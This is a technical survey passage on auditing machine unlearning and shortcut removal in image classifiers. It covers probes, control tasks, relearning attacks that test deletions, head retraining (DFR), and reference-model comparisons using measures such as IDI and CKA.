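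They measured this with control tasks, which have random answers that a probe can only memorise. Their features came from ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, and the real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "cat" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

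| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer, penalising large weights and using fewer training sentences all made probes more selective on this task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably make probes more selective.

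These results favour a linear probe for most audits. A linear probe also matches the threat, since the model's own head is linear and an attacker could replace it with another linear head. But the features may hold information in a form that no linear head can use, so a failed linear probe rules out less than a failed nonlinear one. An auditor who wants to claim that the information was deleted should try both and report a control for each.

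Selectivity has its own weakness, because accuracy on the control task depends partly on the features. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. It scored 74.5% on a control task with random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels isolate what the probe itself learns. A probe can memorise a random label for "cat" only if the features identify the word.

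Control tasks also need adapting for images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the control as random labels assigned to inputs. If every photograph gets its own random label, even the strongest probe will score at chance on new photographs, because the training labels don't help predict the new ones. The random labels therefore have to depend on a property that recurs across photographs. For a bird classifier, an auditor could flip a coin for each species and give every photograph of that species the resulting label.

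Features from the last layer before the head show what a replacement head could use. Earlier layers may hold information that later layers discard, so a claim that the whole network has lost something requires probes at several depths. Comparing layers by accuracy alone can mislead. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

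Reporting only the best result from many layers raises the score that chance alone can produce. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used probes to test whether language models still encode memorised passages. They took the best score over five layers and counted a probe that was nearly always wrong as nearly always right. When the labels were randomly permuted, 5% of the runs still scored above about 92.9%. An auditor with few test examples should estimate the chance score by permuting labels instead of assuming it is 50%.

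### Forgotten classes that a new head recognises

Gao and colleagues trained and tested their probes on both the forgotten and retained classes. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and then made to forget one class.

| Method | Model's own head | Linear probe | Nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
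| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 52.0% |
| SVD | 0.0% | 61.8% | 34.5% |

These methods score within half a point of each other on the output tests, but their probe scores span 31 points. After random labels or SalUn, a new head recognises the class almost as well as the original model did. SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD change the encoder enough to lower the probe score by roughly 20 to 30 points. Their NCC scores fall further than their probe scores, so unlearning has scattered the forgotten images' features more than it has reduced a new head's ability to recognise them.

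Results were similar for unlearning ten CIFAR-100 classes. The original model's probe accuracy on those classes was 75.9%. After unlearning, it was 72.7% for SalUn, 72.1% for random labels, 66.9% for SCRUB and 62.3% for NegGrad+, while the accuracy of the unlearned models' own heads was at most 0.3%.

Unlearning can even make a class easier to identify from the features. After random-label unlearning of one CIFAR-100 class, NCC accuracy on that class was 87.2%, up from 75.0% in the original model. Training on random labels may cause the network to treat all the forgotten images alike, which would group their features together and apart from those of other classes. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so some of this difference may be noise.

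A probe also recognised the class 77.4% of the time in a model retrained without the deleted data, so these scores do not show that the readable information came from that data.

### Rebuilding one row of the head

Gao and colleagues had 5,000 labelled images of the forgotten class to train their probe, all from the CIFAR-10 training set. A person trying to undo a deletion may have only a few. Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, tested how well a deletion could be undone with five images.

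Their prototypical relearning attack averages the features of the five images to get a prototype p and divides it by its length, giving a new row ŵ = p/‖p‖ with a constant of zero. It then mixes the new row with the treated model's own row for the forgotten class:

w = αŵ + (1 − α)w_treated

The attacker mixes the constant in the same way, leaves all other rows unchanged, and trains nothing. The attacker picks an α between 0 and 1 that lowers accuracy on the retained classes by at most one point, so that the model's owner is unlikely to notice.

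On CIFAR-10, the attack raised accuracy on the forgotten class from 0% to 95.3% after SalUn and from 0% to almost 100% after Boundary Expand, a method that moves the forgotten images into an extra class. After plain gradient ascent (NegGrad), the attack raised accuracy to only 2.5%. These figures are for the forgotten training images, including the five used to build the prototype, and may be higher than they would be for new images. The attack also reached 58.7% on a model retrained without the class.

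A low recovery score can mean that the treatment has badly damaged the encoder. On CIFAR-100 with ten forgotten classes, the attack recovered only 11.7% after SalUn, but SalUn had also cut test accuracy on the retained classes from 75.8% to 17.3%. As with the output tests, an auditor should read recovery figures alongside accuracy on the retained classes.

### Relearning without any images

Any test that uses labelled images of the forgotten class faces an objection, which Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, state clearly. The labels may teach the new head a class that the features hardly represented, in which case the auditor has built the boundary that the test then finds. Their own test uses no images at all. It needs only the treated model and the name of the forgotten class:

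1. Draw random vectors from a normal distribution, with as many entries as the encoder has features, and let the treated head classify them.
2. For each retained class, keep the vectors that the head assigns to it most confidently, with that class as their label.
3. Also keep the vectors it assigns least confidently, and relabel them as the forgotten class.
4. Train the head on all these vectors while the encoder stays frozen.

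It may seem strange that random vectors could bring back airplanes. The reason lies in the gradient. Suppose the head takes one training step, with learning rate η, on a random vector s that has the forgotten class f as its label. The step adds η(1 − p_f)s to the row of the forgotten class and subtracts ηpⱼs from the row of each other class j, where p_f and pⱼ are the head's current probabilities for s. For a real forgotten image with features z, the lead of class f over class j then changes by

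η(1 − p_f + pⱼ)(s · z)

The first bracket is always positive, so the lead grows whenever s and z point in broadly the same direction. Dehghani and colleagues prove a version of this for averages, in which one step on the relabelled vectors helps if their mean has a large enough positive dot product with the mean of the real forgotten features. The random vectors don't have to look like the features of real images. The proof covers only a single step, so experiments have to test whether the full procedure works.

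They tried it on ResNet-18 models, removing each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn, and ran the five-image attack on the same models. The table gives average accuracy on test images of the forgotten class. DELETE is a recent method based on distillation.

| Method | After unlearning | Row rebuilt from five images | Head retrained on random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-T | 1.1% | 70.9% | 96.2% |
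| DELETE | 0.0% | 75.9% | 95.2% |
| SalUn | 8.4% | 44.4% | 80.9% |
| Random labels | 12.8% | 41.5% | 71.6% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 1.4% | 33.2% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 1.8% | 23.1% |

The source-free test with random vectors outperformed the five-image attack with real images in every row of the table, but the comparison is uneven. The source-free test is allowed to change every row of the output head, and it lowered retain accuracy by four to five points for Bad-T, DELETE and SalUn. The five-image attack lowered it by 0.1 to 2.4 points for the same three models.

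Dehghani and colleagues propose a summary measure, the Relearning Score, that can stay high even when retain accuracy falls. It is the harmonic mean of the gain in forget accuracy and one minus the loss in retain accuracy. For one class removed with Bad-T, forget accuracy rose from 0.0% to 99.8% and the score was 0.95. These figures imply that retain accuracy fell by about nine points. They acknowledge that the score penalizes this loss only lightly, and they report the accuracies beside it.

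Using no images answers only part of the objection. The same procedure recovered 32.7% on average from models retrained without the class, about as much as from SCRUB, so some of what it detects is a good encoder's general ability to separate unfamiliar classes. The test is also less stable when several classes are missing, because nothing indicates which random vector should stand for which class. The score was zero after DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 classes and 0.28 after it removed ten.

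*One-Point Contraction* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a linear map from the treated model's features back to the original model's, using a small set of images that contains none of the forgotten data. With this map, accuracy on the forgotten data came within 5–15% of the original model's for 14 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Because the map was fitted without examples of the forgotten class, its success on that class suggests that the methods had mostly changed the features in a way that a linear map can undo. The test needs the original model, which an outside attacker may not have.

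A few images, or none, can therefore be enough to reverse some treatments. But when such an attack fails, the class may still be readable. In Dehghani and colleagues' experiments, an attack using five images reached 1.4% on SCRUB, while Gao and colleagues' fully trained probe reached 74.8% on their own SCRUB models.

### Retraining the head to remove a shortcut

Kirichenko and colleagues' DFR uses the same operation as a treatment for bias. To balance the new head's training data across groups, it keeps every held-out image from the smallest group and randomly draws the same number from each other group. It fits the head on ten such draws and averages the weights. Only the strength of the ℓ₁ penalty needs tuning.

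| Dataset | WGA, ordinary training | WGA after DFR | WGA, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The task in MultiNLI is to predict whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the shortcut. On all four datasets, a new head trained on biased features scored within three points of GroupDRO or slightly above it.

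An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues suggests why changing the head's weights is enough. They gave a Waterbirds model the birds alone, the backgrounds alone and the complete images. The score for a complete image was close to the sum of the scores for its bird and its background. If the two contribute almost independently, a new head can reduce one contribution without changing the other.

How well DFR works depends on what the encoder has learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds without pretraining on ImageNet, DFR raised WGA from 6.9% to only 53.9%. The 4,795 training images were probably too few for the network to learn what distinguishes the birds. On CelebA, which is far larger, a network without pretraining still reached 85.0%. Lu and Ji's newer result for DFR on Waterbirds, 81.3%, is also well below 92.9%, though their untreated model was far weaker.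 Kirichenko and colleagues mention later work by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that does not need balanced groups and gives extra weight to held-out examples according to the model's loss on them.

A high score after DFR shows that the features contain enough information about the bird. It does not show that training on Waterbirds put the information there, because easy distinctions can be readable from almost any features. An encoder pretrained on ImageNet that had never seen the Waterbirds training set reached 88.7% with a new head. Another experiment used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half. With an encoder trained only on the digits, a new head could tell coats from dresses 92.1% of the time. When the bottom half showed a car or a truck instead, accuracy was 61.4%, not far above chance.

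### Whether robust training improves the features

GroupDRO trains every layer, so its higher worst-group accuracy (WGA) could come from better features, a better head or both. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) separated the two by fitting a new head to each trained encoder on balanced groups. On Waterbirds, the model from ordinary training had a WGA of 68.8% and the GroupDRO model had 90.6%. With new heads, they had 91.1% and 90.0%.

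Robust training lost its advantage once both the robust and the ordinary models had new heads. No robust method then beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets Izmailov and colleagues tested, which included satellite images and chest X-rays. The best GroupDRO models gained almost nothing from a new head, except on the satellite images, where the test data came from later years than the training data. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that GroupDRO succeeds mainly because it weights the features well in the last layer.

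They warn against relying on Waterbirds for such comparisons. One large network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the bird species, scored 94.0% with a new head before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% afterwards. Because training barely changed the result, Waterbirds is of little use for judging which kind of training produces better features. The results on CelebA and the other datasets are therefore stronger evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

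These scores all measure how well the intended target, such as the bird or the hair colour, can be predicted. Izmailov and colleagues also trained probes to predict the shortcut. On Waterbirds, a probe identified the background with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%, and training had no consistent effect on how easy the background was to predict. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict from the features of many of their models during ordinary training, without any debiasing. An auditor who finds less shortcut information in a treated model should therefore check whether ordinary training would have reduced it too.

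### A shortcut can return with a new head

If a new head can correct a biased encoder, a new head can also make a debiased model biased again. Take an invented encoder with two features. The first is the bird type (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is the background (+1 or −1) without noise. Fitting a linear head by least squares gives these weights:

| Data used to fit the head | Weight on bird | Weight on background | Accuracy on conflicting images |
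|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced groups | 0.50 | 0.00 | 84% |
| 95% aligned | 0.16 | 0.76 | about 0% |

Both rows use the same encoder. The second head is a sensible fit to its training data, because the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time there and the noisy bird feature only 84%. A customer who downloads a debiased encoder and trains a head on their own skewed data could get a head like the second one without intending to.

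Something similar happened in Izmailov and colleagues' GroupDRO runs. In most of them, the final saved model had much lower worst-group accuracy than the best earlier one, and training a new head recovered much of the lost accuracy. The encoder had gone through robust training throughout, but the original head had come to rely more on the shortcut again.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained different heads on one encoder, an ordinary ImageNet network that had not been debiased. They trained one head on normal photographs from nine classes, and another on images that combined objects with random backgrounds. On test images of the second kind, the first head's answer matched the class of the background 14.8% of the time, and the second head's 11.2%. These shares probably include images whose object and background shared a class by chance, about one in nine, because 14.8% is more than the first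 head's total error rate of roughly 14%. The gap of 3.6 points is therefore more informative than either share. It is modest, but changing the head's training data was enough to produce it.

DFR therefore doesn't guarantee that the next head attached to the encoder will ignore the shortcut. Only a change to the features could guarantee that, and testing for such a change requires a probe that predicts the shortcut itself.

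### Probing for the background within each class

Training a probe to predict "land" or "water" backgrounds on the Waterbirds training images is a nearly worthless test for background information, because the background matches the bird type in 95% of those images. If an encoder represents the bird type perfectly and nothing else, the probe can still reach 95% accuracy by answering "water" for every waterbird and "land" for every landbird. A successful debiasing method would then appear to have failed.

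The auditor therefore has to hold the bird type fixed, for example by training one probe on landbirds only and another on waterbirds only, so that neither probe can use bird type to predict the background. However, 3,498 of the 3,682 landbirds are on land, so a probe that always answers "land" scores 95%. The auditor also has to use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two backgrounds, for which a constant answer gives 50%.

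Balancing the data may leave few images. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a balanced sample of waterbirds would contain 112 images, far fewer than the number of features. The validation and test sets are more useful because they are evenly split.

Izmailov and colleagues instead train a single background probe on equal numbers of images from all four groups, which also makes the bird type useless for predicting the background, and they report the probe's accuracy in the worst group. This uses the data more efficiently, but it can miss information. For example, if water moved the features of landbirds in one direction and those of waterbirds in the opposite direction, no single linear probe could predict the background for both birds, though a separate probe for each could do so easily.

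In that situation, a probe trained on landbirds and tested on waterbirds would be wrong nearly every time. Rupa and Andy found the same effect in language models when they trained probes on some memorised passages and tested them on another. After a treatment targeting the direction such probes use, accuracy fell well below 50%. Reversing the answers of a reliably wrong probe makes it reliably right, so an auditor could mistake the low score for thorough erasure. Rupa and Andy therefore report whichever is larger, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy.

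A control task can confirm that a probe uses information beyond the class. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faced a similar problem with probes that predict whether patching a hidden state into a language model will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The paper trained control probes on labels shuffled among the states at each position, which left position exactly as useful to the controls as to the real probes. The real probes still did better in all 50 cases, with AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) higher by 0.26 to 0.28 on average for the two models tested.

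On Waterbirds, the equivalent is to shuffle the background labels within each bird type, so that bird type still predicts the label 95% of the time. If a probe trained on the real labels and a control probe trained on the shuffled labels both score 95%, there is no evidence that the features contain information about the background itself. If the real probe scores 99% while the control stays at 95%, the extra four points come from such information.

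## Choosing the reference model

A probe score means little without a reference for comparison. If a probe recognises a deleted class in 75% of that class's images, the deletion looks like a failure against a target of zero, but it may be a success if a probe on a model that never saw the class scores about as high.

### What a model can read without having seen it

Gao and colleagues also ran their probes on networks they had retrained from scratch without the forgotten classes. The table gives accuracy on those classes.

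| Dataset, classes removed | Original, linear probe | Retrained, linear probe | Retrained, nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 94.0% | 67.3% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 75.0% | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 75.9% | 60.9% | 43.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 | 60.8% | 46.4% | 71.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 | 66.1% | 30.4% | 44.3% |

A model retrained without one CIFAR-100 class scored ten points higher than the original, which had trained on 500 images of that class. One possible reason is that the original encoder, unlike the retrained one, had already fitted the images used to train the probe, which can lower a probe's score on new images. A single class is also a small sample, and some classes are easy.

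Cai and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a larger scale. They measured Knowledge Retention (KR), Lee and colleagues' 2025 name for a linear probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes. *SCOPE* (2026), an earlier paper from Cai's group, calls this the standard deletion audit for methods that work without the original training data. Across 66 combinations of dataset, network and number of forgotten classes, KR was higher for retrained models that were more accurate on the remaining classes. Differences between datasets could explain part of that trend, because both seen and unseen classes are easy to tell apart in an easy dataset. But they cannot explain why KR also rose during the retraining of a network, as its accuracy on the remaining classes improved. The CIFAR-100 results of 75.5% for a retrained network and 4.6% for a random one come from this test.

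The usual explanation is that features transfer. An encoder trained to distinguish the nine CIFAR-10 classes other than airplane learns features that depend on wings, wheels, fur, sky and water. A photograph of an airplane produces an unusual mixture of these features, and a probe trained on labelled airplanes can find a direction that identifies this mixture. The airplane images need not form their own cluster. In plots by Jeon and colleagues, the missing class's images are scattered among the clusters of the other classes. This fits Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result, where the probe did far better than the nearest-centre rule.

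Having related classes in the training data also raises a retrained model's probe accuracy on the removed classes. Gao and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-100 classes that made up two whole groups of related classes, and the retrained model's probe accuracy on them was well below its accuracy on the single class.

### How the reference changes the verdict

Researchers compare treated models with at least five things.

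| Reference | What the comparison can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or chance | Whether a probe can read the class at all | Ordinary training on other classes already exceeds it |
| The original model | Whether the treatment changed the features | A wrecked encoder also differs from the original |
| A model retrained from scratch | Whether the features hold more than the retained data would have put there | Retrained models differ from one another |
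| A model retrained from a pretrained checkpoint | The same, beyond what pretraining supplied | The pretraining data may include the forgotten class |
| A model retrained on balanced groups | Whether a shortcut is stronger than it would be without the skew | A small balanced set can produce a weak model |

Three of Gao and colleagues' treated CIFAR-10 models have probe scores of 92.6% (SalUn), 74.8% (SCRUB) and 67.1% (NegGrad+). All three fail if the reference is random guessing, which would score 10% with ten classes. Compared with the original model's 94.0%, SalUn has changed almost nothing, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ have made the class noticeably harder for the probe to identify. Compared with the retrained model's 77.4%, SCRUB and NegGrad+ have nothing left to remove, and SalUn is about 15 points too high.

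A simple ratio puts the last two comparisons on one scale:

(treated − retrained) ÷ (original − retrained)

The score is 1 for a model as readable as the original and 0 for one as readable as the retrained model. SalUn gets about 0.9, SCRUB about −0.15 and NegGrad+ about −0.6.

The retrained model's score has to come from the same experiment as the unlearned model's, because it depends heavily on how the probe is trained. Jeon and colleagues gave every model a new, randomly initialised head, froze the encoders and trained the heads on a random 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set (1,000 images, of which about 100 would show the forgotten class). On test images of that class, the retrained model's head reached at most 41% accuracy, while the heads of the models unlearned with Bad-T, SalUn and random labels all exceeded 82%. *Erased, but Not Gone* reports 45.1% for a retrained model, using all the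 training data but only ten passes at a low learning rate. Gao and colleagues found 77.4%. All three experiments used a ResNet-18 with one CIFAR-10 class removed.

The encoders also differed, because the 45.1% model started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. That pretraining should have made an unfamiliar class easier for the probe to identify, so the short probe training is the more likely cause of the low score.

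The choice of reference matters for the SSD model whose features gave a probe 70% accuracy on a class that the model's own head never recognised. The model would pass if compared with Gao and colleagues' 77.4%. But its own retrained reference scored 45.1%, 25 points below the SSD model. This gap, unlike the 70% alone, is reasonable evidence that the deleted images still had some influence.

Dehghani and colleagues' relearning test subtracts the Relearning Score of a matched retrained model from that of the unlearned model. The same subtraction on their average accuracies leaves 63.5 points for Bad-T and half a point for SCRUB. A positive difference shows that the class is easier to restore in the unlearned model than in one that never learned it, but it doesn't prove that the unlearned model memorised particular images.

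### The Information Difference Index

A probe on the final features does not test earlier layers. Jeon and colleagues' Information Difference Index (IDI) applies the ratio above to the whole encoder, using mutual information instead of probe accuracy.

Let Y be 1 for an image from the forget set and 0 for any other, and let Z be the features at some layer. The mutual information I(Z; Y) is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. If a tenth of the images belong to the forget set, the uncertainty about Y is 0.47 bits before we know Z. Features that determine Y exactly have a mutual information of 0.47 bits, and features that are independent of Y have 0.

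To estimate it at a given layer, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to that layer, reset the later layers to random weights and train those to tell forgotten images from retained ones. The training objective, InfoNCE, gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so a poorly trained network would underestimate it. They repeat this at several depths, in practice after each block of layers, and compute

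ID(model) = sum over layers of [I(model's features; Y) − I(retrained model's features; Y)]

IDI = ID(treated model) ÷ ID(original model)

Here is an invented example with four blocks, in bits:

| Block | Original | Treated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Sum | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.38 |

The IDI is (1.58 − 1.38) ÷ (1.78 − 1.38) = 0.5, so the treatment has closed half the gap between the original and the retrained model. A negative value means the treated features hold less information about the forget set than the retrained model's do, which Jeon and colleagues call over-unlearning. Head distillation scores exactly 1 because it keeps the original encoder.

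One class was removed from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and five classes were removed from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. EU-5 and EU-10 reset the last five and ten layers, respectively.

| Method | CIFAR-10: IDI | CIFAR-10: test accuracy | ImageNet: IDI | ImageNet: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 95.6% | 0 | 75.9% |
| EU-5 | 0.528 | 95.3% | 0.183 | 71.2% |
| EU-10 | −0.349 | 93.6% | −0.051 | 65.8% |
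| SCRUB | −0.056 | 95.4% | 0.517 | 76.5% |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 95.4% | 0.343 | 75.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the values for SCRUB and SalUn are close to the ratios from Gao and colleagues' probes, although the models and measurements were different. SCRUB does better than SalUn on CIFAR-10, where it nearly matches retraining, but worse on ImageNet, where it closes about half the gap and SalUn closes two thirds. A method's result on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its result on another.

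EU-10 has the IDI closest to zero on ImageNet but loses ten points of test accuracy, so part of its low IDI may reflect features that have become worse overall.

Jeon and colleagues interpret an IDI of 0 as complete removal, which is more than the formula supports. The index sums over layers, so an excess of 0.05 bits in one block and a deficit of 0.05 in another cancel out. It also measures only information about whether an image belongs to the forget set, so when several classes are missing, it doesn't test whether the features still distinguish those classes. If the retrained model resembles the original, the denominator is small and the ratio becomes unstable. The layer-by-layer curves are worth plotting because they show differences that cancel in the sum.

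Retraining took Jeon and colleagues about 44 hours on ImageNet. They suggest that where no retrained model exists, another unlearned model can serve as the reference. The formula shows what this does. If the substitute has an IDI of s when measured properly, every other model's value x turns into

(x − s) ÷ (1 − s)

As long as s is below 1, a substitute reference keeps the methods in the same order, so it can still rank them. But it shifts the zero point, so it cannot show that any method has removed enough. With SCRUB as the substitute on ImageNet, for example, EU-5's value would fall from 0.18 to −0.69, and EU-5 would appear to have removed far too much when it had removed too little.

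### Comparing whole representations

Some comparisons need no labels. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two models arrange the same images in the same way. Pass n images through a model, subtract the average feature vector, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix X. The n × n table XXᵀ then holds the dot product of every pair of images. Do the same with the second model to get Y, and compute

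CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ ÷ (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

This is the cosine between the two tables, each flattened into a vector. It equals 1 if one set of features is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, so the two models' individual features don't have to correspond.

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) removed 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, then compared the treated and retrained models on images from other datasets, including Office-Home (household and office objects) and CUB (200 bird species). In the table, pseudo-labelling (PL) relabels each forgotten image with the most likely remaining class, and DUCK moves the image's features towards the nearest wrong class centre. CKA is given as a percentage.

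| Model | Test accuracy: forgotten / retained | CKA with retrained: Office-Home | CKA with retrained: CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% / 76.5% | 89.8 | 82.1 |
| PL | 1.0% / 76.9% | 91.6 | 84.7 |
| DUCK | 0.9% / 74.5% | 90.7 | 83.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.5% / 76.0% | 87.6 | 79.0 |
| SCRUB | 1.1% / 65.7% | 68.9 | 63.8 |
| SalUn | 9.3% / 19.1% | 9.7 | 8.0 |

All nine methods tested produced features more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's, including PL and DUCK, which had excellent output scores. SalUn, random labels and gradient ascent damaged the features so badly that the features resembled neither model's.

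The original model, before any treatment, already has a CKA of 89.8 with the retrained one on Office-Home, and the best treatment adds less than two points. Kim and colleagues combine CKA with the gap in nearest-neighbour accuracy into a single score between 0 and 1. They don't list a score for the original model, but their formula gives it 0.81. DUCK scores 0.85, fine-tuning 0.81 and SCRUB 0.60. Leaving the model alone would therefore match or beat most of the treatments on this measure, so a high score is informative only if it clearly exceeds the original model's.

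Kim and colleagues recognise that when the forgotten classes are random, ImageNet still contains similar ones, and retraining on those yields much the same features. They instead remove the classes that most resemble those in the comparison dataset, so that few close substitutes remain. The original and retrained models then differ more, which makes it easier to tell whether a treatment has moved the original model towards the retrained one. As the number of removed classes rose from 100 to 300, the output scores of PL and DUCK stayed high while their feature scores fell.

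Retrained models also differ from one another. *Erased, but Not Gone* measures this variation using ten models retrained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Their average CKA with one another was about 0.80 on images of the missing class, compared with 0.93 on retained images. Some variation is expected, because the training data doesn't determine how a model should represent a class it has never seen. The paper resamples the ten models to get a range for each measure, then flags a treated model if at least 95% of its comparisons fall outside that range. On the missing class, the range for CKA was 0.78 to 0.84. The original model scored 0.58, SSD 0.60 and SCRUB 0.52, so SCRUB's features were further from those of the retrained models than the original model's features were.

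Yet a probe on the same SCRUB model identified the class 46.0% of the time, close to the retrained model's 45.1%. Both results can be right, since features can move to an unusual place without making the class easier to recognise. Anyone claiming that a treated model "matches retraining" should therefore specify the measure. The paper treats its test as one-sided, taking a result outside the range as evidence of a difference but not a result inside it as proof of forgetting.

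Kim and colleagues took 4,667 minutes, more than three days, to retrain ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 30 minutes to run PL. They suggest that low CKA with the original model could replace the comparison with a retrained one. The collapsed SalUn model would look like one of the best by that measure, so the measure works only for models that have kept their accuracy.

### References with a history

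A model retrained from a checkpoint starts with what the checkpoint learned. Kim and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 from scratch but started Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K. That larger dataset includes most of the 1,000 classes, so these two retrained references had probably already been trained on the classes they were supposed to exclude. They can still show what the later training added, but not what features a model never trained on the class would have.

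In the extreme case, retraining doesn't change the encoder at all. One of Cai and colleagues' models is a frozen, pretrained face network with a new linear head. Retraining it without a person only refits the head, so KR recognises that person 98.9% of the time both before and after. Including frozen encoders in an average understates the effect of retraining on the other models. Over 21 classification settings, KR recovered 80.1% from original models and 78.4% from retrained ones, a gap of 1.7 points. Twelve of those settings used frozen encoders, where the gap has to be zero, so the average gap in the other nine must have been about four points.

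For shortcut removal, Lu and Ji build the reference model by starting from ImageNet weights and retraining on balanced groups, since the goal is not a model that has never seen a waterbird on water. Its worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 50.3% on Waterbirds, 80.6% on CelebA and 77.4% on SpuCoDogs. DFR did better on all three, so the balanced model does not set an upper limit on behavioural performance. A shortage of data may explain the poor result on Waterbirds, where four equal groups without repeats would contain just 224 images in total. The balanced model is more useful as a reference for restoration, where Lu and Ji's intervention lowered its WGA by only two to three points.

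Lu and Ji's table of probe results omits the balanced model. Within each label class, a linear probe could predict the attribute about as well from the treated models' features as from the untreated model's, with averages less than half a point apart on every dataset. This is good evidence that the treatments left the attribute readable, but not that they left more of it than balanced retraining would have. An encoder that has learned from ImageNet to distinguish lakes from forests will probably still do so after retraining on balanced groups.

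### Is matching a retrained model enough?

Jeon and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as a model that nobody can distinguish from a retrained one. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) similarly describes a model that behaves as if it had trained only on the retained data. On this view, a retrained encoder's ability to separate airplanes from birds is acceptable, because it learned to do so from pictures that the owner may keep using. A treatment that pushes readability below the retrained encoder's level removes information that nobody asked to remove.

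Cai and colleagues reply that taking a person's photographs out of a face service's training set does not stop its customers from identifying that person, and that a better encoder makes it easier. The main standard for deletion in *SCOPE* is likewise that the classes cannot be recovered from the features. Gao and colleagues lean the same way, suggesting that a method could outperform retraining by accepting slightly lower accuracy in exchange for features that transfer less. NegGrad+ did so on CIFAR-10, with a probe score ten points below the retrained model's and retain accuracy about two points lower, though Gao and colleagues found such cases rare among existing methods.

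Specifying who receives what resolves much of the disagreement. In Cai and colleagues' setting, the service keeps its weights and releases only features, so recipients depend on those features and changing them can protect someone. But a recipient who also has the photographs can run them through any public face network, and editing one service's features can't prevent that. Strict unreadability makes sense for released features, but it is a poor general test of whether a company has honoured a request to delete data.

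For a deletion request, the auditor needs several models retrained without the deleted examples, with the same starting weights, training procedure and probe as the treated model. If the pretraining data included those examples, pretraining must also be redone without them, however much compute that takes. *Erased, but Not Gone* relies on retrained models throughout, but calls them a diagnostic lens and not a universal axiom.

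A service that releases features should aim for zero or chance under both KR and nonlinear probes. It can then compare against the original model to check that the features remain useful for everything else. ERASE, Cai and colleagues' own method, aims for this.

Which standard applies to a debiased classifier depends on how it will be used. If it ships with a fixed head, a model retrained on balanced groups is a sensible comparison, since the owner only needs the background to stop determining the prediction. If customers will train their own heads on skewed data, the owner would need background probes within each bird type to score near 50% balanced accuracy. A balanced model that starts from ImageNet weights would probably fail that test too.

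## Restoring a shortcut through the original output head

A probe can read the background from the features of almost any encoder that starts from ImageNet weights, so probing cannot show whether a debiased bird classifier still uses the background to make predictions. Lu and Ji built the Association Restoration Test (ART) to test this. The auditor keeps the treated model's encoder and its own head, enlarges the part of each feature vector that varies with the shortcut, and counts how many predictions change.

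### Two heads on one encoder

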